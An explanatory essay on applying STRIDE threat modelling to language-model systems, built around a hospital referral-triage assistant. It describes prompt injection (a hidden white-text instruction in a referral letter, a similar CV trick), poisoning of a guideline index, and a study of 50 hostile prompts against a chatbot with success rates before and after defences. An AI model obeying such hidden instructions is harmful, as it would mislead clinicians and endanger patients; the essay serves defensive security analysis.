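# Threat modelling for AI systems: STRIDE, decision quality and human-AI interaction

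## Threat modelling, STRIDE and the parts of a language-model system

Threat modelling is a structured way of finding out what can go wrong with a system, preferably while its builders can still change the design. A team draws a diagram of the system, works through it looking for problems, decides what to do about each one and then asks whether the search was good enough. The best-known checklist for the search is STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that two Microsoft security specialists circulated inside the company in 1999. Threat modelling and STRIDE are both older than today's language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. Engineers now use them on products that contain such models, and how well they fit depends a good deal on what Microsoft originally wanted them for.

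### Four questions

In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce threat modelling to four questions. One of the fifteen, Adam Shostack, who used to run threat modelling at Microsoft, explains why each question is worded as it is in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024).

The first question is "What are we working on?", and a team often answers it with a sketch on a whiteboard. In Shostack's 2014 book, whose introduction Packt reproduces under the title *How To Use This Book*, the question was "What are you building?" Shostack dropped "building" because it suggests that the team must go back over everything it has already built, and "you" because it sounds like an outside consultant. The second question is "What can go wrong?" It avoids the word "threat" because technical people get stuck arguing about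 what counts as one. The third question is "What are we going to do about it?", and the team may answer it by fixing the problem, accepting the risk, passing it to someone else or redesigning the feature.

Shostack ends with "Did we do a good job?" and the manifesto with "a good enough job". He worries that "good enough" takes attention off the long term, because it is hard to say what would be enough, but his own version is not much easier to apply. In *Threat Modeling*, the 2006 article that set out Microsoft's method for outside developers, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues concede that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Two years later, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack still listed measurement as an open research problem.

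The four questions can be applied outside computing. Shostack thinks they would work for crossing a busy street. People narrow the questions to computer security through the definitions and checklists they use to answer the second one.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and assets

Security writers use "threat" sometimes for an attacker and sometimes for a harmful event that might happen. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), the paper that introduced STRIDE, uses the second sense. It defines a threat as a possible event, malicious or not, that would harm files, data in transit or other system resources. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the event happen, such as a file with lax permissions, and an attack is an intruder's attempt to exploit that weakness.

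The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary that collects definitions from its publications. Most of its definitions of *threat* include harm to an organisation's mission, image or reputation, and to individuals. But the harm must come through a system, by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. These routes are close to the STRIDE categories. They exclude the serious harm someone can do by believing and acting on a wrong summary that no one has tampered with. Another definition in the same entry, from a NIST publication on engineering secure systems, is more useful for systems whose output people act on, because it covers any potential cause of unacceptable asset loss, whatever the route.

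An asset is anything of value to a stakeholder that a threat model is meant to protect. NIST's examples of an *asset* include hardware, data, humans, capability and reputation. By that standard, a hospital's patient database and its ability to see urgent patients first are both assets. NIST's definition of *vulnerability* is also broad and covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software.

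So the official vocabulary has space for people and organisations. The checklist has less.

### STRIDE at Microsoft

Kohnfelder and Garg's paper appeared on 1 April 1999 in *Interface*, an internal Microsoft journal, with a recommendation from the company's Security Task Force that every product team use the model during design. People outside Microsoft could not read it for more than a decade. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* credits the paper as the first to structure the process of finding threats. It gave product teams a way to find threats themselves. In the same piece, Shostack contrasts it with an analysis of smart cards that he and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote at about the same time, in which the experts did the thinking and handed over their results.

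Each letter of STRIDE stands for a category of threat that violates one property a secure system should have. The pairs below follow *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), a handout for Microsoft's developers, and the examples come from that chart and the 1999 paper.

| Category | Property it violates | What happens | Classic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone or something passes for another | A web page copies the log-on screen and collects passwords |
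| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data or code | An intruder alters a packet as it crosses the network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Information reaches a person with no right to it | A customer list turns up on a web site |
| Denial of service | Availability | Users lose the service, or it slows to a crawl | An attacker crashes a web site |
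| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone gains powers that nobody granted | A remote internet user runs commands on the machine |

The 1999 version was broader than the table suggests. Its examples include accidents, such as faulty code corrupting data or a user mistakenly deleting sensitive files with no audit trail to show who did it. A supplementary list covers threats that software cannot completely deal with and that also need policies and procedures, such as administrators who turn rogue or who browse untrusted web sites with full administrative rights. Kohnfelder and Garg therefore knew that the people around a system could defeat it, but they were thinking of misuse of privileges. They did not include the case of a person who uses the system exactly as intended and comes away with a wrong belief.

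### From a diagram to a list of questions

To use STRIDE on a whole system, a team needs a diagram of it. Microsoft's engineers settled on the data flow diagram, which shows a system as external entities (people, web sites and other systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (such as files and databases) and the data flows between them. For threat modelling, Microsoft added trust boundaries, dotted lines that mark where data or control passes between parts with different privileges. Hernan and colleagues call these perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Shostack reports that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

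A threat model depends heavily on an accurate diagram. Hernan and colleagues use the example of Fabrikam, an invented company that collects accounting files from its sales force and produces weekly reports. Their first diagram shows data going into a database but nobody reading it. The customer never mentioned a reader, so a designer might consider one out of scope. But someone will read the database, and reading it brings real threats, so the second diagram includes a reader. Hernan and colleagues also warn against diagrams with "psychokinesis", meaning data that passes straight from a user's head to a disk with no process in between.

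With a diagram in hand, the early teams at Microsoft would take each piece in turn and try to think of a spoofing threat against it, then a tampering threat, and so on. This was haphazard, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* recalls, and the engineers came to notice that some categories make no sense for some elements. A data store merely holds data and runs at no privilege level, so there is no privilege to elevate. Out of this came STRIDE per element, a chart of which categories to check for which kind of element:

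| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Data store that is a log | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 4 |

Microsoft's own documents differ on which checks apply to data stores. Hernan and colleagues apply three to every store. The Microsoft post adds a fourth, repudiation, for all of them, because an attacker may flood or falsify a log to deny something later. Shostack applies the fourth check only to stores that are logs. This fits the reasoning best, so the table uses his rule.

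A tick in the chart only shows where to look for threats. For "tampering with a data flow", for instance, Microsoft's engineers had ready-made threat trees, which are branching lists of the ways a general threat can come about. One branch covered messages that an attacker sends a second time. Applying it to Fabrikam showed that a salesperson could submit the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii, a threat that had not come up in the earlier discussion of the system.

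People get only two checks, spoofing and repudiation, because someone can impersonate a person and a person can deny having done something. According to the Microsoft post, an external entity could be anything, including a human being, and tampering, disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege "don't really make sense" for it. Stopping there is sensible for someone who ships software and has no control over the customer's staff, but it means the method excludes whatever goes on in the user's head.

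The chart grew out of an unpublished study by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard of publicly catalogued software flaws and of cases that came to Microsoft's security response team. Shostack did not claim that it applies universally. He described it as focused on the issues for which Microsoft releases updates, and suggested that other organisations might extend or replace it. He also said that how to help engineers model people was an open problem, and gave phishing (fraudulent messages that trick users into giving up passwords) as an example of what happens when they fail to.

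These early papers offer little evidence that the method works. Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case, Microsoft teams found a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. This is testimony from the people who developed the method, without a comparison group. They also warn that checking components one at a time proves nothing about the whole system, because threats often appear only when sound components are combined.

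### What a language-model application consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text that plausibly continues or answers it. In a working product, the model is one of several components, most of which are ordinary software. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions sent to the model with each request. Many products also use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on material that was not in its training data. Tools are functions that the model's output can trigger, such as sending an email or changing a record. Logs record the inputs, the outputs and what anyone did in response.

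The threats also depend on where the model runs. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between organisations that train their own model, those that run a model obtained elsewhere and those that call somebody else's model over a network. Organisations in the last group have no training process to defend, but they have to consider what information each call discloses to the provider.

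The system prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's request all reach the model as text. This creates a security risk because the model has only that text to determine which parts the developer intended as instructions and which as material to work on, and it can get this wrong. Prompt injection is input text that a language model treats as an instruction although its source has no authority to give one. It can be direct, when the attacker types to the model, or indirect, when the attacker plants the text in a document that the model will read later. The OECD lists both kinds in its summary of the attack taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published for NIST as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

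OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition of its ten leading risks for language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would not have made the list if the ranking had been based on recorded incidents. OWASP says the count is low because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, and the ranking is not evidence for either explanation. In both cases, OWASP's advice is sound. It tells teams to assume that someone will eventually get the model to follow instructions it shouldn't, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

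Data poisoning is the corruption of training or reference data so that a model's later output is wrong. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) reports that it is also on OWASP's 2026 list. An attacker who cannot interfere with a model's training can still poison the product if they can edit the documents it retrieves. A false statement in a retrieved passage is enough, even if the passage contains no instructions.

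### A hospital assistant in 59 questions

For example, a hospital might use an assistant built on a language model to help decide how soon to see each patient referred by a general practice. The assistant summarises the referral letter and proposes an urgency grade, which a nurse confirms or changes.

The diagram has two external entities, the referring practice and the nurse. It has four processes (intake, prompt assembly, the hosted model and booking) and two data stores, an index of clinical guidelines and a log. Eight data flows connect them:

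1. The practice sends a letter to intake.
2. Intake extracts the text and passes it to prompt assembly.
3. Relevant passages go from the guideline index to prompt assembly.
4. Prompt assembly joins the letter and the passages to the system prompt and sends the whole to the hosted model, which an outside company runs.
5. The model returns a summary and a proposed grade to booking.
6. Booking shows both to the nurse.
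7. The nurse sends back a decision on the grade.
8. Booking arranges the appointment and writes the proposal and the decision to the log.

One trust boundary runs between the practice and the hospital, and another between the hospital and the company that runs the model. A third lies inside flow 4, where one block of text contains both the hospital's own instructions and a letter from outside. The drawing cannot show it because a data flow diagram has no symbol for a boundary in the middle of a flow.

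Running the chart over the diagram is simple arithmetic:

| Element | Number | Checks for each | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entities | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Processes | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Guideline index | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Log | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Data flows | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 16 | | 59 |

The total depends on choices that a reasonable team could make differently. It would be 58 under Hernan and colleagues' rule for stores and 60 under the rule in the Microsoft post. A team could also argue that the hosted model is an external entity because the hospital doesn't control it. The model would then get two checks instead of six, and the total would fall to 55. Drawing the model as a process is safer, because otherwise the team wouldn't check the new component for tampering or elevation of privilege. The diagram also breaks the Fabrikam rule about readers and writers, since it doesn't show who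 maintains the guideline index or who reads the log. Adding those two people, with one data flow each, would add at least ten questions.

The 59 questions don't correspond to 59 threats, because some will have several answers and others none that anyone needs to act on. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* points out that every data flow is at risk of its three threats whether or not the team cares about them. Tampering with flow 1 includes someone altering a letter on its way to the hospital and, as at Fabrikam, a genuine letter arriving twice. Tampering with the guideline index is data poisoning. Prompt injection has no row or column of its own because its category depends on what it achieves. For example, a sentence hidden in a letter might change a grade or leak another patient's details.

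Two of the 59 questions concern the nurse directly: whether someone else could sign in under the nurse's name, and whether the nurse could later deny having confirmed a grade. Suppose the model leaves a warning sign out of its summary and proposes a routine appointment. The nurse, with forty more letters to get through, clicks "confirm", and the patient waits for months. Nobody impersonated anyone or altered any data, and the log is accurate. On a very generous reading, the model's mistake might count as tampering, alongside Kohnfelder and Garg's faulty code, but no STRIDE category would cover the nurse's part in it. OWASP does have a category, misinformation, for wrong output credible enough to influence a human decision, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it is among the top risks by number of incidents.

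### What "hybrid" means

The hospital needs a hybrid threat model, meaning a single model that covers both the technical components and the people and organisation that use them. It keeps the 59 questions and adds others about the nurse's decision and what the hospital could lose. Security specialists also use "hybrid" for methods that combine several existing security techniques, but such a combination may still cover only the software. Some existing methods cover more of the organisation than STRIDE does. For example, PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) starts from business objectives.

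Threat modelling of AI systems is also separate from using AI to write threat models. The Shostack + Friends Blog similarly distinguishes AI that a business offers its users from AI that helps its developers write and secure code. A hospital could ask a chatbot to draft answers to all 59 questions, and the quality of those drafts would be worth studying, but this would not change the list, which has only two questions about the nurse.

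## What STRIDE's six categories mean for a language model

Each of the hospital's 59 questions pairs a STRIDE category with an element of the diagram, such as tampering with the hosted model. The team must know what tampering with a language model looks like to answer that question, but Microsoft wrote its definitions with files, packets and passwords in mind. Several researchers have since rewritten them. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to working systems, keeps its definitions close to Microsoft's.

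### The six categories at the hospital

In ordinary software, a spoofer can pass for a person, a web site or a program file. Shostack's chart gives the examples of Bill Gates's account, microsoft.com and ntdll.dll, a file that Windows programs depend on. In *LLM in the Middle*, the impostor poses as a user, developer or administrator to misuse the model. An attacker could also impersonate the model itself, by setting up a server that passes for the company running the hospital's model. Prompt assembly would then send that server every referral letter, and booking would show the nurse whatever grades the server returned.

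Ordinary tampering might change a program file on a disk. *LLM in the Middle* extends the category to training data, retrieved documents, the model's inputs and outputs, and the settings of the machine it runs on. The hospital's guideline index is an easy target. Someone with permission to edit it could reword the passage about which symptoms need an urgent appointment, and the model might then propose "routine" for letters that mention those symptoms. A team can detect a changed program file by comparing it with a known good copy. Tampering with a guideline is harder to detect because guidelines are supposed to change, and the errors are not obvious from reading them.

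Repudiation means denying that you did something. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* (2007) gives the ordinary example of a shopper who pays by card and later claims not to have bought anything. An attacker who gives a language model hostile input can escape responsibility if the system keeps poor logs or doesn't check who is using it. The source-code audit in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) leaves repudiation out because it looked for weaknesses in code, not in record-keeping. The hospital needs to include it. Its log holds the model's proposal and the nurse's decision, but not the letter as the model received it or the guideline passages that went with it. If a patient comes to harm and the practice insists that its letter mentioned coughing blood, the hospital can't show whether intake lost the line, the model skipped it or the practice never wrote it. Running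 the letter again won't settle the matter, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

Information disclosure usually means that someone reads a file or listens in on a network connection, but a language model can also give information away while access controls stay intact. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), which pairs the risks of language-model applications with their counterparts in ordinary web security, lists several ways this can happen. A model may repeat something it memorised in training or read in the text it has been given, and an attacker may extract information through repeated queries. The hospital didn't train its model, so memorised patient records are a small worry as long as the company that runs the model doesn't train on the letters. But if the hospital added old referral letters to the guideline index as worked examples, the software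 could retrieve one patient's letter while the model was summarising another's, and the first patient's diagnosis would turn up in the second patient's summary.

*LLM in the Middle* adds waste to the crashes and slowdowns that ordinarily count as denial of service. An attacker who steals the key to a paid model can run up the owner's bill or use up their allowance. At the hospital, someone could send intake hundreds of very long letters. If the hospital has bought a fixed amount of use per day, these could exhaust it, and genuine letters would wait until the next day or until nurses went back to reading them unaided.

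Microsoft's 2007 post illustrates elevation of privilege with a buffer overflow, a programming flaw that can give an anonymous outsider the rights of the program under attack. *LLM in the Middle* defines the language-model version as unauthorised control of the model or of system resources. How much harm this does depends on what the model's output can trigger. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* matches elevation of privilege with "excessive agency", OWASP's term for a model with more power to act than it should have. The hospital's model can only propose a grade, and a nurse must approve urgent appointments. If the hospital let booking accept urgent grades without the nurse, anyone able to influence the model through a letter could get an urgent appointment.

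### A healthcare system with 33 data flows

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE per element to a larger design, an assistant that answers medical questions from patients and doctors. The design is based on openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots, but moves the patient database inside the system and runs the model on the organisation's own infrastructure. One component plans how to answer each question, and another carries out the plan, which may involve patient records, a translator, a medical knowledge base and outside analysis models.

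Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and 33 data flows. Its eight trust boundaries surround the users, the patient-record platform, the outside resources, the planning and execution components, the exchange with the model, the repository that supplies new model versions, the store and deployment of those versions, and the logs. They treat components inside a boundary as trusted and concentrate on data that crosses it, though they mention insiders who misuse legitimate access. The hospital would have to apply this rule carefully, because whoever maintains its guideline index works inside the boundary and could do more damage than most outsiders.

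Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the language model as a process rather than a data store, because the chart has no checks for spoofing or elevation of privilege on a data store. If they had called somebody else's model over a network, as the hospital does, they would have drawn it as an external entity. The hospital's team would then have to look for most threats to the model on the data flows into and out of it, where the chart has no check for elevation of privilege.

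They also sort threats into three families. Conventional threats, such as stolen passwords, would exist without any language model. Adversarial threats target the model as a machine learning system, for instance by extracting what it memorised. Conversational threats work through the text that users and outside sources feed to the model, and prompt injection is the main one. A single STRIDE category can include threats from all three families. For example, a conventional denial-of-service attack might exploit an unpatched flaw in the web application, an adversarial one might overload the model's context window (the text it can take in at once), and a conversational one might use a prompt that demands a huge amount of computing. The adversarial and conversational attacks are hard to tell apart, but separating both from the conventional one is useful because the people who patch web servers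 are usually different from those who look after the model.

For lack of space, Nagaraja and Bahsi work through only one element of each kind. Their rules, which give every data store four checks, would produce 167 questions for the whole diagram, and the published elements account for 15. Readers can follow the method but can't judge how thorough the full analysis was. Researchers have since built attack trees on the analysis. Nagaraja and Bahsi also exclude two risks that matter to the hospital. They leave the poisoning of training data to the contract with the model's supplier. They also assume that the model's output is trustworthy, which rules out over-reliance, or accepting AI output that is wrong. On that assumption, the model could omit a warning sign from its summary only if somebody attacked it.

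### STRIDE-AI and its chatbot test

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, changed the checklist itself. Mauri and Damiani had already used the same name for an earlier method, and the two are easy to confuse. In the 2026 version, each category has a new meaning specific to AI:

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service offers free access to a well-known model and records the private code that users paste in |
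| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants triggers in training data that later cause wrong classifications |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | With logging switched off, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patient data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially built inputs maximise delay and energy use |
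| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets the model to produce content that its safety training forbids |

Most of these meanings are narrower than the ones in *LLM in the Middle*. Spoofing here means a fake model, so a team that used only this table might not ask whether someone could sign in as the nurse. Information disclosure covers only what a model memorised, which is the hospital's smallest concern under that heading. The table is a good source of extra questions for a team that already knows STRIDE, but a poor replacement for the original. The last row is also debatable, because getting a chatbot to write something forbidden breaks a rule but gives the attacker no new power over any computer unless the system acts on the text.

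The method has four steps and forms one phase of a longer security assessment. The team maps the data flows from where data enters to the model's output, and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the map, a term Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't define. The team then goes through the table at each boundary, draws attack trees for the threats it finds, and chooses defences according to a risk score.

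Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried this on a chatbot in a sandbox. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, answered questions about an invented company's products and took in customer emails. In the threat model, those emails were a way in for attackers. The researchers assembled 50 hostile prompts, ten of each of five kinds, and ran each one three times, for a total of 150 runs. An attack counted as a success if the chatbot strayed from its job, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the replies. At first, 80% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped the retrieved text in labels that set it apart from instructions.

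A fall of that size is very unlikely to be luck. Three runs of one prompt aren't three independent attacks, so 50 is the safer sample size. Even with that sample size, the rough 95% intervals are 67% to 89% before the fixes and 8% to 27% after. But the results include success rates of 15%, 75% and 85%, and none of these matches a whole number of successes out of the 30 runs for each kind of attack. Perhaps Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rounded to the nearest 5%.

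The success rate of direct jailbreaks, in which an attacker normally types straight into the chat to get round the model's rules, fell from 70% to 10%. This drop is a bigger puzzle, because both fixes deal with retrieved text and should have left direct jailbreaks largely unaffected. Something else in the system prompt may have changed, but Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't describe any such change.

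The improvement is also hard to attribute to the new categories, because labelling outside text is general advice that a team can follow without any threat model. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, mentions it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* as one way to make attacks harder. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz claim that their method correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk, but every kind of attack worked at least 70% of the time, so almost any such prediction would have come true. To show that the mapping helps, they would need to compare their results with those of a second team using plain STRIDE, and to test the fixes with new attacks, because a real attacker rewords a prompt that fails. They would also need to check that the chatbot still answered customers properly. They acknowledge that relying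 on one sandbox case is a primary limitation.

### An instruction hidden in a referral letter

Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction in white text for the model to grade the patient as urgent. David C describes nearly the same trick with a job applicant's CV, which contains a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. It isn't obvious which STRIDE category this trick belongs in.

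A team that looks at the entry point will call it tampering, because the text that reaches the model now contains an instruction that the hospital didn't write. Nagaraja and Bahsi classify prompt injection as tampering twice, once under the data flow from the user and once under the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which models assistants connected to outside tools, also classifies prompt injection as tampering, and puts even over-reliance in that category. The label fits well if someone altered the letter on its way to the hospital, but less well if the practice added the line itself, since the letter then arrived as it was written.

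If the team looks at the authority the line claims, the threat is spoofing instead, because a sentence from outside is posing as an instruction from the hospital. Nagaraja and Bahsi come close to this reading when they list malicious prompts from an impostor component under spoofing. If the team looks at the effect, the threat is elevation of privilege, because the letter's author gets to set a grade that only the hospital should set. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put indirect injection in this category. David C reaches much the same view without using STRIDE. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can get it to use its privileges on their behalf.

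Other researchers give an attack more than one label. *LLM in the Middle* classifies malicious web content retrieved by an application as tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. It adds elevation of privilege when an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, executes instructions hidden in an email. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes each injection along nine dimensions, including whether the source is trusted and whether a person would notice the instruction. The hospital's letter would count as hidden and, if the hospital knows the practice, as coming from a trusted source. This description is more useful than a STRIDE category because it shows that the easy defences of blocking unknown senders and asking the nurse to watch for strange sentences would fail.

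The disagreement is mostly harmless when a team is looking for threats, because finding the hidden line three times wastes only a few minutes. Microsoft's 2007 post says that STRIDE is "not a rigorous classification mechanism" and that its categories overlap. But the choice of label does matter when the team is choosing defences. The same post recommends sorting threats into categories because each category has its own set of defences, so a team that has classified a threat should know how to deal with it.

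The standard defence against tampering is something like a digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed the letter. The standard defence against spoofing is a check on the sender's identity. A genuine letter from a genuine practice passes both checks even if it contains the hidden line. Elevation of privilege is the more useful label, because the usual response to it is to limit what the model can do. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

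The hospital nearly follows this rule already, since the practice can openly write "urgent" and the nurse decides. The hidden line makes the practice's wish look like the model's own assessment, so the nurse may give it more weight. None of the three labels leads to a defence against this.

### Whether STRIDE still fits

Microsoft, where STRIDE began, now thinks AI breaks many of the assumptions behind traditional threat modelling. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) gives three reasons. The same input can produce different outputs. Models tend to follow instructions, which reach them mixed with data. A system with tools and memory can turn one failure into a chain of failures.

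Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, wants to change much less. He still applies STRIDE to the entire system, including the part that contains the language model, and he thinks ordinary data flow diagrams can show models and their tools. He accepts that STRIDE may miss threats specific to language models, and PHANTOM-B is his extra checklist for those.

*Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) is more pessimistic about STRIDE. It concludes that using the six categories as guide words makes the risks of machine learning difficult to identify, because STRIDE is old and machine learning has come into practical use only recently. Age alone is a weak argument against STRIDE. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* gives ordinary web counterparts for both sensitive disclosure and excessive agency, and at the hospital each of the six categories helped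 identify a threat worth discussing.

Variable output is also less of a problem for STRIDE than Microsoft suggests, because teams using STRIDE only have to consider what could happen, not predict exactly what a program will do. It matters more later, when the team tests whether a defence works, because a test that passes today may fail tomorrow on the same letter. A failure that affects one letter in a thousand would occur about once a week at a hospital that receives 200 letters every working day. Microsoft also claims that traditional threat modelling assumes risks can be completely mitigated, which is unfair because a team can answer the method's third question by accepting a risk.

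The mixing of instructions and data is a much better reason. David C compares it with SQL injection, a weakness in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Developers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and Shostack calls it currently unsolvable.

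The ordinary diagram also falls short here, because it can't show the trust boundary inside flow 4. Microsoft advises teams to treat the whole prompt-assembly process as a security boundary, and the hospital should do so. Writing "contains text from outside" beside flow 4 would be enough, so Shostack is right that the team can keep its drawing, provided someone adds that note.

Neither Microsoft nor Shostack supports the argument with a trial comparing the methods, and Microsoft sells security products while Shostack sells training. In practice, both would give the hospital similar advice, which is to keep looking for impostors and altered files and to add over-reliance to the list.

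## Assets in the data, model and infrastructure layers

In STRIDE per element, the team looks for ways to attack each element of a diagram. An asset-centred analysis starts instead with a list of things that have value. For each asset, the team states which properties it must keep, asks how it could lose them, and then names the threats. For example, the hospital's guideline index has value because the model's proposed grade may depend on a passage from it. Its text must stay as the hospital approved it. Someone could reword a passage without permission, so tampering is a threat.

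The new order gives the same answer as the chart for a data store, but it is still useful because much of what matters in a machine-learning system never appears on a diagram of the finished product. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out that an attacker can change a model's decisions without attacking the model itself, by interfering with its training data, the training process or the tests that developers use to validate it. The hospital's diagram shows none of these because the model is trained and tested elsewhere.

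### Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani developed the older of the two methods called STRIDE-AI. Their first version, from 2021, covers only data. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) extends it to models and to what they call artefacts, such as hardware design. They wrote it for machine learning in general, before most organisations used language models.

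The method follows a model's life cycle. Developers collect and prepare data, then train, tune, deploy and maintain a model, which includes retraining it when its performance drops. Each stage uses or produces assets, which Mauri and Damiani sort into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. They work out how 18 of these assets can fail: eight kinds of data, six parts of the model and four artefacts. Neither paper works out how actors, processes or tools can fail.

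To find the failures, they borrow failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which began in the military and spread to aerospace and other manufacturing. A failure mode is a way in which something can fail, and an effect is the waste or harm that follows. Their version has four steps:

1. The asset's owner lists its functions, including what it must not do.
2. The team notes what each function needs from other assets, which links the assets into a network.
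3. The team looks for defects that could impair a function, and records a cause or effect for each.
4. A security analyst matches the failure modes to threats.

The fourth step uses STRIDE, but Mauri and Damiani redefine its six security properties for machine learning:

| Property | Threat | Meaning for a machine-learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | One can verify that an output came from the model |
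| Integrity | Tampering | No unauthorised party can change or add to information that the model uses or generates during its life |
| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
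| Authorisation | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs |

For training data, they define confidentiality more exactly. Let *f* be the training set, *e* one entry in it and *F* the model trained on *f*. Let *F*′ be the model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, where a random entry *r* replaces *e*. The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* at work can infer no more about *e* than someone who observes *F*′. If *e* were a patient's referral letter, including it in the training data would leave the patient no worse off. A nearest-neighbour model, which labels each new item by copying the label of the most similar training example, fails this test completely because the training set is part of the model. Whoever hosts the model also gets the data.

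Mauri and Damiani define availability unusually broadly: the boundary the model has learned between its categories should be "essentially correct". A model that runs well but usually gives the wrong answer would therefore count as unavailable.

### One asset worked through: training data from solar farms

Mauri and Damiani try the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at the solar farms of Lightsource, a European renewable energy company. Sensors at each site send readings to a data logger, a card that signs and forwards them to the company. The company labels the readings meant for training and streams them to an outside platform that trains the model on them.

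The asset is this stream of training data, which is meant to supply labelled examples. It fails if enough examples are missing, false or wrongly labelled, so it needs authenticity and integrity. The matching threats are spoofing and tampering. A spoofer could pose as the platform to the company, or as the company to the platform. Someone tampering with the stream could add false readings or change the labels on genuine ones.

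The analyst then draws a threat tree for tampering and crosses out the threats that existing defences already prevent. This removes the branch for false readings, because the data loggers sign what they send. The branch for changed labels stays because the company adds the labels after the signing, so an attacker inside its systems could mark failing equipment as healthy without invalidating any signature.

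The team reaches this useful finding by asking what properties the data needs to serve its purpose. No comparison shows whether a team with a plain data flow diagram would have missed it. Such a team might have checked the stream for tampering, seen the signatures and stopped there, though a careful team might have looked further. The evidence for the method is its inventors' analysis of one system. They rate both threats as medium risks, on a scale they admit can give inconsistent results.

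### From failures to threats at the hospital

The FMEA questions work well on the guideline index. The index should supply the current passage on the symptoms in the letter and must not supply one the hospital has withdrawn. An obvious failure is that nobody replaces an old guideline when a new one comes out. The chart would probably have missed this, because no one has tampered with anything. The best reason to use FMEA alongside STRIDE is that it helps find failures caused by accidents and neglect.

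The problem arises in the fourth step, where every failure has to be classified as one of the six STRIDE threats. Mauri and Damiani classify defective requirements as denial of service, though they concede that nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements. The old guideline would have to be classified the same way, since it makes the model's output less useful. A team that then looked up defences against denial of service would find ways to handle floods of traffic, which would not get the index updated.

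The nurse is even harder to fit in. Nurses are actors, one of the six kinds of asset, and a hospital could easily ask the FMEA questions about their work, including "What could go wrong with this asset?" and "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" One answer is that a nurse sometimes confirms a wrong grade at the end of a long shift. But the analyst will find no property that this violates, because the redefined properties cover a person's mistake no better than the originals did.

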